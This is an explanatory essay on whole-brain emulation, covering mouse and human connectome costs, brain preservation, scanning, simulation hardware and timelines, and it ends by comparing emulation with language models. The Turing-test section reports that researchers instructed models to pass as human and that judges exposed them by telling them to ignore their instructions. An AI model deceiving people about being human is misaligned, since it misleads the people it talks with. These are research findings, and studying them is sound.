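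The network has four parts. The first computes the image that fell on the mouse's retina, given the film and the position of its pupil. The second tracks the animal's behaviour, such as its running speed. Both feed the third, a large shared core that learns general patterns in how visual cortex responds. The fourth converts the core's activity into a prediction for each recorded neuron. To model a new mouse, the team kept the core fixed and retrained the other three parts. This gave more accurate predictions than training a network from scratch on each animal.

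The team tested the twin on films not used in its training and compared its predictions with real recordings. The modelled neurons also responded most strongly to lines at the same positions and angles as the real neurons did. A researcher can therefore try thousands of images on the twin and show a living mouse only the most interesting ones.

The twin is still a simulation rather than an emulation, because its builders trained it to match neural activity without giving it the brain's wiring. The core's units do not correspond to particular cells, and the modelled neurons have no synapses with one another. Switching off one modelled neuron would therefore leave the predictions for all the others unchanged, whereas silencing a real neuron can affect thousands of others.

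### The whole mouse cortex on a supercomputer

Other teams have focused on size. In November 2025 a Japanese and American group presented a simulation of the entire mouse cortex, run on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) reports that it has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses across 86 regions. Each neuron is modelled as hundreds of compartments.

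The simulation took up to 32 seconds to compute one second of brain activity. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller. He thinks a similar model of a whole macaque brain, with about 6 billion neurons, would fit on Fugaku.

The wiring again came from many animals. The team used the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and of connections between regions. The connection database records which regions send axons to which, but not which individual neurons form synapses, so the team had to generate the synapses. The model has no plasticity or neuromodulation, and only rough sensory input. Arkhipov himself warned that being able to run a model does not make it complete or accurate.

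The cortex also holds only a small share of a mouse's neurons. About 52 million of the 70 million are in the cerebellum, which the simulation leaves out. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026) still cited the Fugaku run as the example of a whole-cortex mouse simulation. That run used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes, each a small computer.

Simpler models need far less hardware. Schons estimates that about 20 graphics processors could run all 70 million neurons if each were as simple as possible. Computing power is therefore no longer the main obstacle to a mouse model, at least at the level of point neurons. The necessary data are still missing, starting with the connectome.

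### What a complete map would cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, published an estimate of the cost of a complete mouse connectome. According to Schons's summary, imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading, in which people correct the software's tracing, would cost another $7–21 billion. The whole project could take 17 years.

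Proofreading is expensive because people must correct the software's mistakes. The software may break one neuron into several pieces or join parts of different neurons into one, and either mistake can assign many synapses to the wrong cell. Schons reports that a person needs 20 to 30 minutes to correct a fly neuron but may need 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has more branches. If every mouse neuron took 40 hours, the whole brain would take 2.8 billion hours, or about 1.4 million years of full-time work.

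Dividing these costs by the number of neurons makes the projects easier to compare.

| Work | Cost per neuron |
|---|---|
| First worm connectome, 1986 | About $16,500 |
| Recent connectomes of small animals | About $100 |
| Proofreading a rodent neuron, current methods | About $1,000 |
| Proofreading in the Wellcome estimate | $100–300 |
| Everything, for a $1 billion mouse connectome | About $14 |

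The fall in cost per neuron from $16,500 to $100 doesn't carry over to mammals, where proofreading alone costs $1,000 per neuron. At that rate, correcting 70 million neurons would cost $70 billion, well above Wellcome's range. The cerebellum may explain part of the difference, because most of its neurons are very small and should take less time to proofread.

Automated proofreading has changed these figures most directly. In May 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a system trained on thousands of human-checked neurons. When the tracing software proposes joining two fragments, PATHFINDER scores whether the result has the shape of a real neuron and rejects unlikely joins. Schons says it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. That would lower Wellcome's estimate to roughly $90–260 million, about the same as the cost of imaging. This assumes that the system works as well across a whole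 brain as it has so far. The software has many more chances to make a mistake on an axon that crosses the brain than on one in a small sample.

### Swelling the tissue and labelling the cells

Expansion microscopy reduces the need for electron microscopes. An ordinary light microscope cannot distinguish objects less than about 200 nanometres apart, and the finest parts of neurons are 10 to 20 times smaller than that. Technicians form a gel inside the tissue, anchor the tissue's molecules to it and soften the tissue so that it can stretch. When they add water, the gel swells and moves the molecules apart while roughly preserving their arrangement. If the tissue expands 20 times in each direction, two points 10 nanometres apart end up 200 nanometres apart, far enough for a light microscope to distinguish them.

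The LICONN method expands tissue about 16-fold. Its developers traced the neurons in a piece of mouse cortex of about a million cubic micrometres, which took 6.5 hours to image. At that speed, one microscope would need more than 300 years to image a whole mouse brain, so a five-year project would need about 65 microscopes running day and night. A faster system, ExA-SPIM, has imaged whole mouse brains in 24 hours per colour, but at a resolution much too coarse to trace every neuron.

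Researchers can also stain expanded tissue to show particular proteins. One team has shown more than 20 in the same piece of mouse brain. These stains could reveal molecular details that electron microscopy misses, such as which receptors a synapse has.

Molecular barcoding aims to make proofreading easier by making neighbouring neurons look different. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, uses harmless viruses to carry genes for 18 marker proteins into a living mouse's neurons. Each neuron makes its own combination of the proteins. After the mouse dies, technicians expand the tissue and stain it repeatedly with antibodies to see which proteins each cell contains. If the trace of an axon breaks off and a nearby fragment has the same combination, software can join the two, even across a gap of hundreds of micrometres.

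Eighteen proteins that are each present or absent allow about 262,000 combinations. A mouse's brain has 70 million neurons, so hundreds of them would share each combination, and software would also have to use the position and shape of the fragments. In a test on mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with the barcodes as with a single colour. The sample was about 0.01 cubic millimetres, or less than 1/40,000 of the brain.

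Researchers are now trying to map larger pieces of mouse brain. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health started BRAIN CONNECTS, a $150 million programme of 11 projects. Two of them aim to map up to 10 cubic millimetres each, about ten times the MICrONS volume. One project, led by the Allen Institute, uses two electron microscopes with 91 beams each. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 such microscopes.

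Schons now sees a path to a full mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million, or less than $1.50 per neuron. But later in the same essay, he estimates that the first one would cost in the low hundreds of millions and only subsequent ones would cost tens of millions. The higher figure seems more realistic, because even with much less proofreading, most of Wellcome's imaging costs would remain unless expansion microscopy also proved cheaper at full scale.

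A connectome would still be only part of an emulation. Schons guesses that a first convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, if researchers first succeed with a smaller brain such as a fly's. He says it could easily cost ten times as much and take ten years longer. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many animals, so the first emulated mouse would probably not be a copy of any individual mouse.

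## The human brain: what scanning and running one person would take

A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's and more than 2,000 times the volume. Mouse modellers pool measurements from many animals, but a team uploading a particular person couldn't do the same, because that person's memories exist in only one brain. The team would have to preserve the brain when the person died, slice and image it, trace its neurons, turn the tracings into a model and run the model on a computer.

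### What doctors could record during her life

Doctors could record only a tiny fraction of Ruth's neurons before she died. Optical methods require genetically altered neurons, so for now doctors would have to use electrodes. Zanichelli and colleagues describe operations on eight patients in which researchers recorded 596 neurons with thin silicon probes, at most about 100 at a time, for 10 to 20 minutes. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes. Functional MRI, which tracks oxygen in the blood, covers the whole brain without surgery, but even at a resolution of one cubic millimetre, each measurement combines the activity of tens of thousands of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will probably never be possible.

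Ruth's upload would therefore depend on what a laboratory could learn from her dead tissue and on general knowledge of how each type of human neuron behaves. Researchers get some of this knowledge from tissue that surgeons remove during operations. The tissue stays alive in a dish long enough for them to measure how its cells fire.

### Preserving a brain after death

Preservation organisations have stored several hundred people who hoped for future revival, and thousands more have signed up (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026, *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*). Nobody has revived any of the people stored. Some organisations cool the body and use chemicals to limit ice formation. Others use aldehydes, which link proteins together so that they do not decay. Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation combines the two methods and has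 kept the fine structure of animals' brains largely intact. It also stops all activity in the tissue, and nobody knows how to restart it, but this would not matter for an upload as long as the tissue still held the necessary information.

In animal experiments, preservation can begin under deep anaesthesia while the heart is still beating, but for a person it begins only after the heart has stopped and a doctor has declared death. By then, clots may keep preservative chemicals from reaching parts of the brain, and the cells have started to break down. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, asked 22 people who work in preservation how long it would take for at least 95 percent of synapses to become untraceable if cooling began within minutes. Most thought the chance of this would reach 50 percent between three hours and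 five days after the heart stopped, and their answers clustered most around 12 to 24 hours.

A team waiting at Ruth's bedside might start preserving her brain within ten minutes of her death. If she died alone at night, much of her wiring could be gone by the next evening. The practitioners saw distance from a team and careless work as two of the most likely reasons for failure. They also listed the possibility that current methods preserve too little even in the best conditions.

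### Whether preserved structure holds memories

Surgeons sometimes cool a patient so far that the brain's electrical activity stops. Patients routinely recover after 30 minutes in this state with long-term memories and personality largely unaffected. *Structural brain preservation* treats this as evidence that long-term memories depend on lasting structures rather than continuous activity. Short-term memory probably depends on activity, so an upload of Ruth might not remember her last conversation.

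*Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes an experiment in which roundworms kept a learned behaviour after researchers froze and revived them. One of the article's authors worked on the experiment, and no independent team has repeated it.

Neither result shows which structures hold the memories. When mature neurons from the hippocampus get cold, they lose the small spines on their dendrites where many synapses sit. The spines grow back in the same places when the cells warm up, so some other part of the tissue must preserve their positions, at least for a while. If a team cooled Ruth's brain before fixing it, the resulting wiring diagram might be missing many synapses.

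Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists in autumn 2024 for *What are memories made of?* About 70 percent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than in molecular details. But only 46 percent agreed that anyone could, in principle, read a specific memory from a static map of a brain and its molecules, while 32 percent disagreed. The researchers also asked for probabilities, and put a similar question to 334 American physicians in October 2025.

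| Group | Claim about a very well-preserved brain | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroscientists | It holds enough to decode at least some long-term memories | 41% |
| Neuroscientists | It could yield an emulation with the animal's long-term memories, using recordings from other animals of the species | 40% |
| Neuroscientists | The same, using recordings from that animal | 62% |
| Physicians | It holds much of the information behind a patient's memory and personality, so that revival might one day be possible | 25.5% |

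The second row comes closest to Ruth's situation. All four figures assume nearly perfect preservation, so her real chances would be lower. Although the median was 41 percent, the neuroscientists' answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent. Memory specialists gave a median of 30 percent and other neuroscientists 50 percent, though this difference could be due to chance. Only 12 percent of the specialists and 7 percent of the others replied to the invitation, and people interested in such questions may have been more likely to finish the survey.

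Most physicians do not study memory, so their answers are better evidence of the care Ruth might receive. About 71 percent would allow doctors to prescribe a blood thinner before death to improve preservation. For a patient who had chosen assisted dying and was already unconscious, 44 percent would allow the procedure to begin before the heart stopped, and 29 percent would not. Gizmodo points out that the survey's three authors all work in cryonics, the preservation of people for later revival. They have an interest in favourable answers, although they published the wording of their questions.

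The neuroscientists did not agree on how much detail a scan must capture, but a majority thought that reading a memory would, in at least some cases, require knowing the types and locations of individual biomolecules. If they are right, a scan that shows only the shapes of cells would not be enough.

### Slicing and imaging

Ruth's brain would be about 93 millimetres high. At 30 nanometres per slice, that makes about 3 million slices. Existing machines cut much smaller pieces of tissue, so technicians would first have to divide the brain into blocks, and software would have to match the severed axons on either side of every cut.

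Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue, works with thicker slices. The LICONN method's 16-fold swelling would turn 1.2 litres of brain into about 4,900 litres of gel. At the speed of LICONN's test on mouse cortex, 0.001 cubic millimetres (measured before swelling) in 6.5 hours, one microscope running all year would cover

8,760 hours ÷ 6.5 hours × 0.001 mm³ ≈ 1.3 mm³

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so scanning one would take roughly 900,000 microscope-years, or 90,000 microscopes running for ten years.

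LICONN's developers used ordinary optics. The ExA-SPIM system captures image points about 56 times as fast, but its resolution is too coarse. If engineers could combine its speed with LICONN's resolution, the total would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years. An ExA-SPIM microscope costs $175,000 to $250,000, so the 16,000 needed to finish in a year would cost $2.8–4 billion. Staff, chemicals and buildings would cost extra, and each additional round of staining to show more proteins would require imaging the brain again.

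For electron microscopy, Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000 microscopes working for ten years.

| Method | Microscope-years for one human brain | Molecular detail |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion microscopy at LICONN's speed | About 900,000 | Selected proteins |
| Electron microscopy | About 300,000 | Very little |
| Expansion microscopy with optics 56 times faster | About 16,000 | Selected proteins |

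Nobody has built the machine described in the last row, or tried expansion microscopy on anything close to a whole human brain. Uneven swelling during expansion could distort the tissue or break the thinnest axons.

X-ray imaging is much faster at low resolution. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of about ten particle-accelerator laboratories in Asia and the Pacific, can image a cubic millimetre of brain per minute. At that speed, one X-ray beam could scan a human brain in a little over two years. The images would show cells and long-distance fibres but not individual synapses, because they resolve details only down to 300 nanometres. One proposal is to expand the tissue first. Expanding it 16-fold in each dimension would multiply its volume by about 4,100, so a single beam would need more than 9,000 years at the present speed.

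Storing the images would be another problem. At a resolution of 10 nanometres and two bytes per image point, a human brain would produce 2–2.8 billion terabytes of data. A resolution of 25 nanometres would reduce this to 128–180 million terabytes. The best compression software shrinks electron microscope images up to 128-fold without spoiling the later tracing, which would reduce the 10-nanometre total to roughly 16–22 million terabytes.

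The finished wiring diagram would be far smaller. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, so recording the sending and receiving neurons takes about 9 bytes per synapse. A human brain has an estimated 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, so the full list would take about 1,000 to 9,000 terabytes. A laboratory could save space by deleting images once software had traced them, but it could not then check the images to correct tracing mistakes.

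### Tracing the neurons

In 2024 Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues published a reconstruction of the largest piece of human brain yet imaged in enough detail to trace its wiring, about one cubic millimetre of cortex from a patient who had surgery for epilepsy. Software found about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses in it, but the original release included only 104 fully proofread neurons.

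Zanichelli and colleagues give the sample's share of the brain as 0.00007 percent in one place and 0.000001 percent in another. One cubic millimetre out of 1.2 million is about 0.00008 percent, so the first figure is about right and the second is roughly 80 times too small.

Expert reviewers spent over 3.5 hours correcting the reconstruction of each neuron. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or about 150 million years of full-time work. If Google's PATHFINDER software reduced the work 80-fold, as Schons says it can, almost 2 million years of work would remain. These estimates may be too low for neurons in the cortex, because the sample was only 0.17 millimetres thick and many of its neurons extended beyond the edges. But about 80 percent of human neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small, so they may take less time to correct.

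Proofreading a rodent neuron costs about $1,000. At that rate, proofreading a human brain would cost $86 trillion. Schons calculates that the total cost per neuron would have to fall to about one cent for a human connectome to cost roughly $1 billion. Software would therefore have to trace nearly all of Ruth's neurons without human help.

Nobody knows how many tracing errors an upload could tolerate. McKenzie and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers cut whole dendritic branches off neurons in the visual cortex, destroying thousands of synapses. The neurons still responded to lines at nearly the same angles. This suggests that some brain functions survive a lot of damage. But a memory of one childhood afternoon might depend on fewer connections than the ability to see a line.

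### Turning the map into a model

Modellers would next have to work out from the scan how strongly each synapse acts and how each neuron responds to its inputs. Some evidence suggests that they could. Researchers measured synapses in mouse cortex electrically, then imaged the same synapses with an electron microscope, and found that larger ones were reliably stronger.

Rules learned from mice may not carry over to people. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a study in which macaque neurons received two to five times fewer synaptic inputs than mouse neurons. They also note that researchers know little about basic quantities in the human brain, such as the number of synapses per neuron in each area. Small samples from many areas and many people would help fill this gap long before anyone could scan a whole brain.

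The model would need at least a simulated body, since people deprived of their senses soon stop functioning normally. It is less clear how closely this body would have to match Ruth's. Her skill at playing the piano, for example, depends partly on the lengths and weights of her fingers. But people who lose a limb or receive a cochlear implant keep their memories and character, so a generic body might be enough if the model could learn to use it.

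### The computing power to run it

Zanichelli and colleagues consider two kinds of model. One uses simple point neurons, and the other divides each neuron into five compartments and has synapses that briefly weaken or strengthen with use. Simulating a human brain in real time with the second kind would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, close to Kurzweil's estimate for capturing an individual.

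Synapses account for 98 percent of this total. The program updates each of about 170 trillion synapses every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times a second, and the total allows about 8 operations per update. The neurons themselves need about 3.3 million operations a second each:

- Synapses: 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 10,000 × 8 ≈ 1.36 × 10¹⁹
- Neurons: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 3.3 × 10⁶ ≈ 0.03 × 10¹⁹

This is about eight times the speed of El Capitan, a US supercomputer that performs 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Data centres built for AI can in theory exceed 10²⁰ operations a second, but most of that speed comes from circuits designed to multiply large matrices, and those circuits are hard to use for a brain model.

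Memory is a tighter limit. Schons estimates that a human model would need 1 to 3 petabytes (1,000 to 3,000 terabytes) of working memory. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra processor holds up to 288 gigabytes, so the model would fill about 3,500 to 10,400 of these processors. Each reads about 8 terabytes a second, so reading its full memory once takes 36 milliseconds. If the program had to read everything at every 0.1-millisecond step, the model would run about 360 times slower than a living brain, however fast the processors could calculate.

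Programmers can avoid most of this reading with event-driven methods, which update a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Neurons in human recordings often average 0.5 to 4 spikes a second, so most synapses would need a few updates a second instead of 10,000. The equations for the neurons themselves would still take about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, because neurons' voltages change continuously. The computer would also need memory for every synapse, including the idle ones.

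Communication is the other constraint. A neuron's spikes may have to reach thousands of others spread over many processors, which sit idle while they wait for messages. This problem has worsened because processors have sped up faster than memory and the links between processors. Every two years over the past two decades, peak processor speed has grown 3-fold, memory speed 1.6-fold, and link speed 1.4-fold. Schons estimates that a human model would need about 20,000 graphics processors and expects them to spend most of their time moving data.

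### Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai has simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, describe simulating 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. Schons dates the run to 2024 and says it covered about five minutes of brain activity.

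One second of activity took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons averaged 7 spikes a second, and about 119 seconds at 30 spikes a second. The commonly quoted speed of 1/120 of real time comes from the second figure. The team's earlier paper, *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), explains that memory and communication limited the speed, rather than calculation. Some parts of the brain have up to 35 times as many outgoing connections as others, which makes it hard to share the work evenly among processors.

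Lu and colleagues based the network only loosely on one person's brain. They scanned one of the paper's authors with MRI and divided the brain into about 24,000 small blocks. The amount of grey matter in each block determined its number of neurons, and a scan of the nerve fibres determined how likely any two blocks were to be connected. The program then generated the connections between neurons from these probabilities. All the neurons were leaky integrate-and-fire units. They had about 560 synapses each on average, while a real neuron may have as many as 10,000, and the strengths of these synapses did not change through learning.

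The team adjusted the strengths of the synapses until the model reproduced the author's resting functional MRI signals, with an average correlation of 0.93. As with other fitted models, the match is weak evidence that the network was right. The team had also fitted a network of only 200 million neurons, which matched the signals about as well as larger ones did, so the match did not depend on simulating all 86 billion neurons.

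A harder test used 30 pictures that an author had rated for pleasantness. The team used the recorded signals to fit the input to the model's visual area, then let activity spread from there. Across the whole brain, the model's signals correlated with the real ones at 0.53 on average, and its predicted ratings correlated with the author's at 0.575. The model had captured something about how that brain responds to pictures, but it could not have contained the author's memories, because MRI does not show individual synapses.

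An earlier Japanese simulation covered only the cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons, and ran 578 times slower than real time. It reproduced the activity of cells involved in a reflex that keeps the eyes on a moving scene. Both projects showed that computers can simulate a human-scale number of neurons, but neither had a wiring diagram of a human brain to work from.

### Learning is the largest unknown

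For Ruth's upload to live as she had, its synapses would have to change with experience as hers did. A scan would show the state of her synapses at death, but the modellers would also need to know the rules by which synapses change.

The best-known rule depends on the timing of spikes. If the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, the synapse between them strengthens, and if it fires shortly after, the synapse weakens. A simple version sets the change in strength w as

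Δw = +A × e^(−Δt/τ) if the sender fires first

Δw = −A × e^(−Δt/τ) if the receiver fires first

Δt is the time between the two spikes, A is the largest possible change and τ sets how quickly the effect fades as Δt grows. With A at 1 percent and τ at 20 milliseconds, spikes 10 milliseconds apart change the synapse by 0.6 percent, while spikes 100 milliseconds apart have almost no effect. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that these simple rules fail to predict what happens when neurons fire in rapid bursts. More complex rules consider several spikes at once or model the calcium that enters the synapse.

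Researchers have tested such rules mostly by stimulating cells in the laboratory, and they do not know how well the rules describe a brain in everyday use. This is hard to find out because lasting changes take hours or days and involve long chains of chemical reactions, including the production of new proteins. Mapping works only on dead tissue, so it cannot show the same synapses before and after learning. Sleep, hormones and drugs also affect what a brain retains.

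Small errors could build up. If a faulty rule made some of Ruth's synapses strengthen by 1 percent a day more than they should, they would be twice as strong as intended after 70 days. An upload might seem exactly like her for its first hour and become a different person, or stop working, within months. Researchers would have to run the model for months to discover such an error.

The rules of plasticity are probably much the same in most people, apart from genetic differences. If so, researchers could learn most of them from animals and donated tissue, then use them in every upload. Plasticity would then be one large research problem, but each person would still need their own scan.

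Without the rules for lasting synaptic change, engineers could still run a copy with frozen synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate computing needs for two models, and both leave out lasting changes. If everything else were correct, a frozen copy of Ruth could recognise her daughter, talk about her childhood and explain how to design a bridge. It could follow a conversation for as long as ongoing activity and brief synaptic changes kept it in memory, and would then forget it.

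The case of Henry Molaison gives some idea of what a frozen copy, whose synapses cannot change, would be like. After surgeons removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain in 1953, he could talk normally but soon forgot the conversation. He still improved with practice at drawing shapes that he could see only in a mirror. A frozen copy could not do even that, because practice also changes synapses. Living neurons also adjust their sensitivity to keep the brain's activity within limits, and nobody knows how long a frozen network would behave normally without this adjustment.

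Operators could restart such a copy from the same state for each task, and it might do useful work in short sessions. It could keep written notes, as people with severe memory loss do. But it could not master a new profession, or even new design software, so it would not meet any definition of AGI that requires learning unfamiliar work.

### When it might happen

Schons suggests that the first human emulation could run by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. His estimate, published in 2026, assumes that researchers first succeed with an animal that has fewer than a million neurons. He calls it optimistic and says the cost could easily be ten times higher and the date 20 to 50 years later.

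The cost estimate also seems to assume that equipment will get much cheaper. In the same essay, Schons says a first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices. He doubts that AI will speed up the whole project as much as it has sped up tracing, because many of the slow steps involve tissue chemistry and handling.

The neuroscientists whom Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed in 2024 expected a much longer wait. Their median estimates for a human emulation were a 10 percent chance by 2075, a 50 percent chance by 2125 and a 90 percent chance by 2200. They expected a worm emulation around 2045 and a mouse emulation around 2065. The survey offered no choices between 2095 and 2125, so the 2125 date is approximate. The respondents answered before Google released PATHFINDER in 2025, and some might now choose earlier dates.

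The two forecasts are for different achievements. Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic, built from many people's data, without any one person's memories and personality. The survey defined an emulation as a digital copy that behaves indistinguishably from the particular brain it is based on. This difference may explain part of the gap of more than 75 years, and it makes the later date more relevant to Ruth. If the median neuroscientist is right, some organisation would have to store her brain safely for about a century.

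## AI systems built without copying a brain

The language models that now pass short Turing tests are not built from brain scans. By early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had become the first to pass one in a controlled experiment, and nobody had yet built a faithful emulation of even a worm. Kurzweil predicted that machines would converse like people before anyone uploaded a mind. That prediction has held up much better than his prediction that brain research would supply much of the machines' software.

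### Turing tests against a human rival

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes two experiments that follow Turing's original format. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), adds a third. In each game, a judge exchanged text messages with a person and a program on a split screen, then chose which was human. If judges could not tell a program from a person, they would choose the program half the time.

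The first two experiments limited each game to five minutes. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each played four rounds as a judge and four as the human rival, which gave 1,023 games to analyse. The median conversation had only eight messages.

The researchers instructed all the language models to convince the judge that they were human, and gave them background information such as recent news. They also gave some models the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. To check that the judges were paying attention, the researchers included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules.

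| Program | Games won, students (5 minutes) | Games won, online participants (5 minutes) | Games won, online participants (15 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
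| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both groups, judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person 73 percent of the time. Without the persona, they picked it only 36 percent of the time. Bergen's explanation, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, is that the models can appear human-like but are less able to work out what that would take. A defender of emulation could point out that the models needed human help to pass, though that help was a set of written instructions rather than a brain scan.

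The 15-minute experiment addresses the objection that five minutes is too short. It used 205 new online participants and 396 games, and the median conversation had 22 messages. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had retired by then. Both language models still won more than half their games, but only GPT-5's lead was even marginally significant.

Jones and Bergen's results are also relevant to Kapor's argument that a judge could expose a machine by asking about the experience of living as a person. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest that the models' training text contains so much about being in love, or feeling the wind on one's face, that such answers are easy to imitate. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or told the program to ignore its instructions. However, judges chose their own tactics, so better judges may simply have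 preferred these.

Few judges tested intelligence the way Turing imagined. Judges made small talk in 61 percent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test may now measure how human a program seems rather than how intelligent it is.

Passing also depends on who is judging. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave software 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games and asked it to pick out the human. The original judges had chosen correctly in 55 percent of these pairs. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text, chose correctly in 89 percent, and the language model Claude Opus 4.6 in 78 percent. With the persona, accuracy fell to 40 percent for the human judges and 59 percent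 for Claude, but changed little for GPTZero. The transcripts therefore contained differences that people missed. The best detectors were newer than the programs they judged and may have been trained on those programs' output, so they might do worse against current models.

### The bet remains open

None of these experiments settles Kurzweil's bet with Kapor. In the bet, judges would question each candidate for two hours, eight times as long as the longest of these games. The committee could choose experts as judges, whereas Jones and Bergen recruited ordinary people and did not pay them extra for being right. The bet's rules exclude machine assistance, so its judges could not use a detector.

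The published rules also leave the committee to decide how many trials the machine must pass. Kurzweil specifies only that each session has at least three. If the judges ranked the candidates at random, the machine would meet the ranking condition in all three trials about 18 percent of the time, and in at least one about 92 percent of the time. A machine that nobody could tell from a person might therefore win or lose the bet depending on how the committee combines the trials.

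Kurzweil, a committee member or the Long Now Foundation can call a session at any time, and the last is due in 2029. Nobody appears to have held one yet. In October 2025, the Metaculus forecasting question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) showed an 85 percent chance that Kurzweil would win. That seems reasonable given the results since, although a two-hour interview would give a skilled judge far more chances to catch a contradiction in an invented life story.

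### From predicting text to doing tasks

A language model is a network of simple artificial units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. The version of Llama 3.1 in these tests has 405 billion weights. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

In the first stage of training, the network reads a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. Over N tokens, the average penalty is

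L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the network gave to the correct token xₜ after seeing the earlier ones. If p was 0.25, the penalty for that token is 1.39, and if p was 0.5, it is 0.69. The program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the penalty, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Nobody writes rules of grammar or facts about the world into the network. It picks them up because they help with prediction: the next line of a worked physics problem is easier to guess for a network that can do the physics.

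The second stage turns a text predictor into a system that answers questions and carries out tasks. Developers train the network on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

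Such a network performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token it produces. At ten tokens a second, faster than most people talk, Llama 3.1 needs about 8 × 10¹² operations a second. That is about a thousandth of Kurzweil's estimate for reproducing what the brain's regions do, and less than a millionth of Zanichelli and colleagues' larger estimate for a real-time model of a human brain. Training takes far more computation. Meta used about 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train the model, which would take a computer running at Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ operations a second more than a century.

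### What the designers took from neuroscience

The basic unit of these networks began as a model of a nerve cell. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a neuron as a device that adds up its inputs and fires if they reach a threshold. A modern artificial unit still does something similar:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are inputs, the w's are weights, b is a constant, and f is a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. This unit is even simpler than a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron because it has no voltage that changes over time and sends no spikes.

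Neuroscience also contributed a few later ideas. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's experiments on the visual cortex of cats, begun in the 1950s, inspired networks that recognise images by detecting simple features first and combining them in later layers. Reinforcement learning grew partly out of psychologists' studies of how animals learn from reward. AI research has also helped to explain the brain. In the 1990s neuroscientists noticed that dopamine neurons behave much like the error signal in a reinforcement-learning algorithm that computer scientists had already devised.

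Much of what makes language models work did not come from studying the brain. Backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how to change each weight, is an application of calculus, and many neuroscientists doubt that brains do anything closely equivalent. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017 to improve machine translation. Its central step, called "attention", lets the network weigh every earlier token by its relevance to the current one. The researchers chose this method because it translated well and ran efficiently on processors that do many multiplications at once.

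Kurzweil expected engineers to take much more from the brain than they have, and the region-by-region simulations he forecast do not exist. McCulloch and Pitts's neuron could count as reverse engineering, but the idea was already more than sixty years old when he made his forecast. AI was built without a finished science of the brain, and researchers now often use it to help develop that science. They use trained networks to predict activity in a mouse's visual cortex and to trace neurons through microscope images.

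### What AI could do by late 2026

Conversation is only a small part of intellectual work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tests these systems on tasks that people have also done. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They find that horizons on METR's tasks, mostly in software, are doubling about every 3.6 months.

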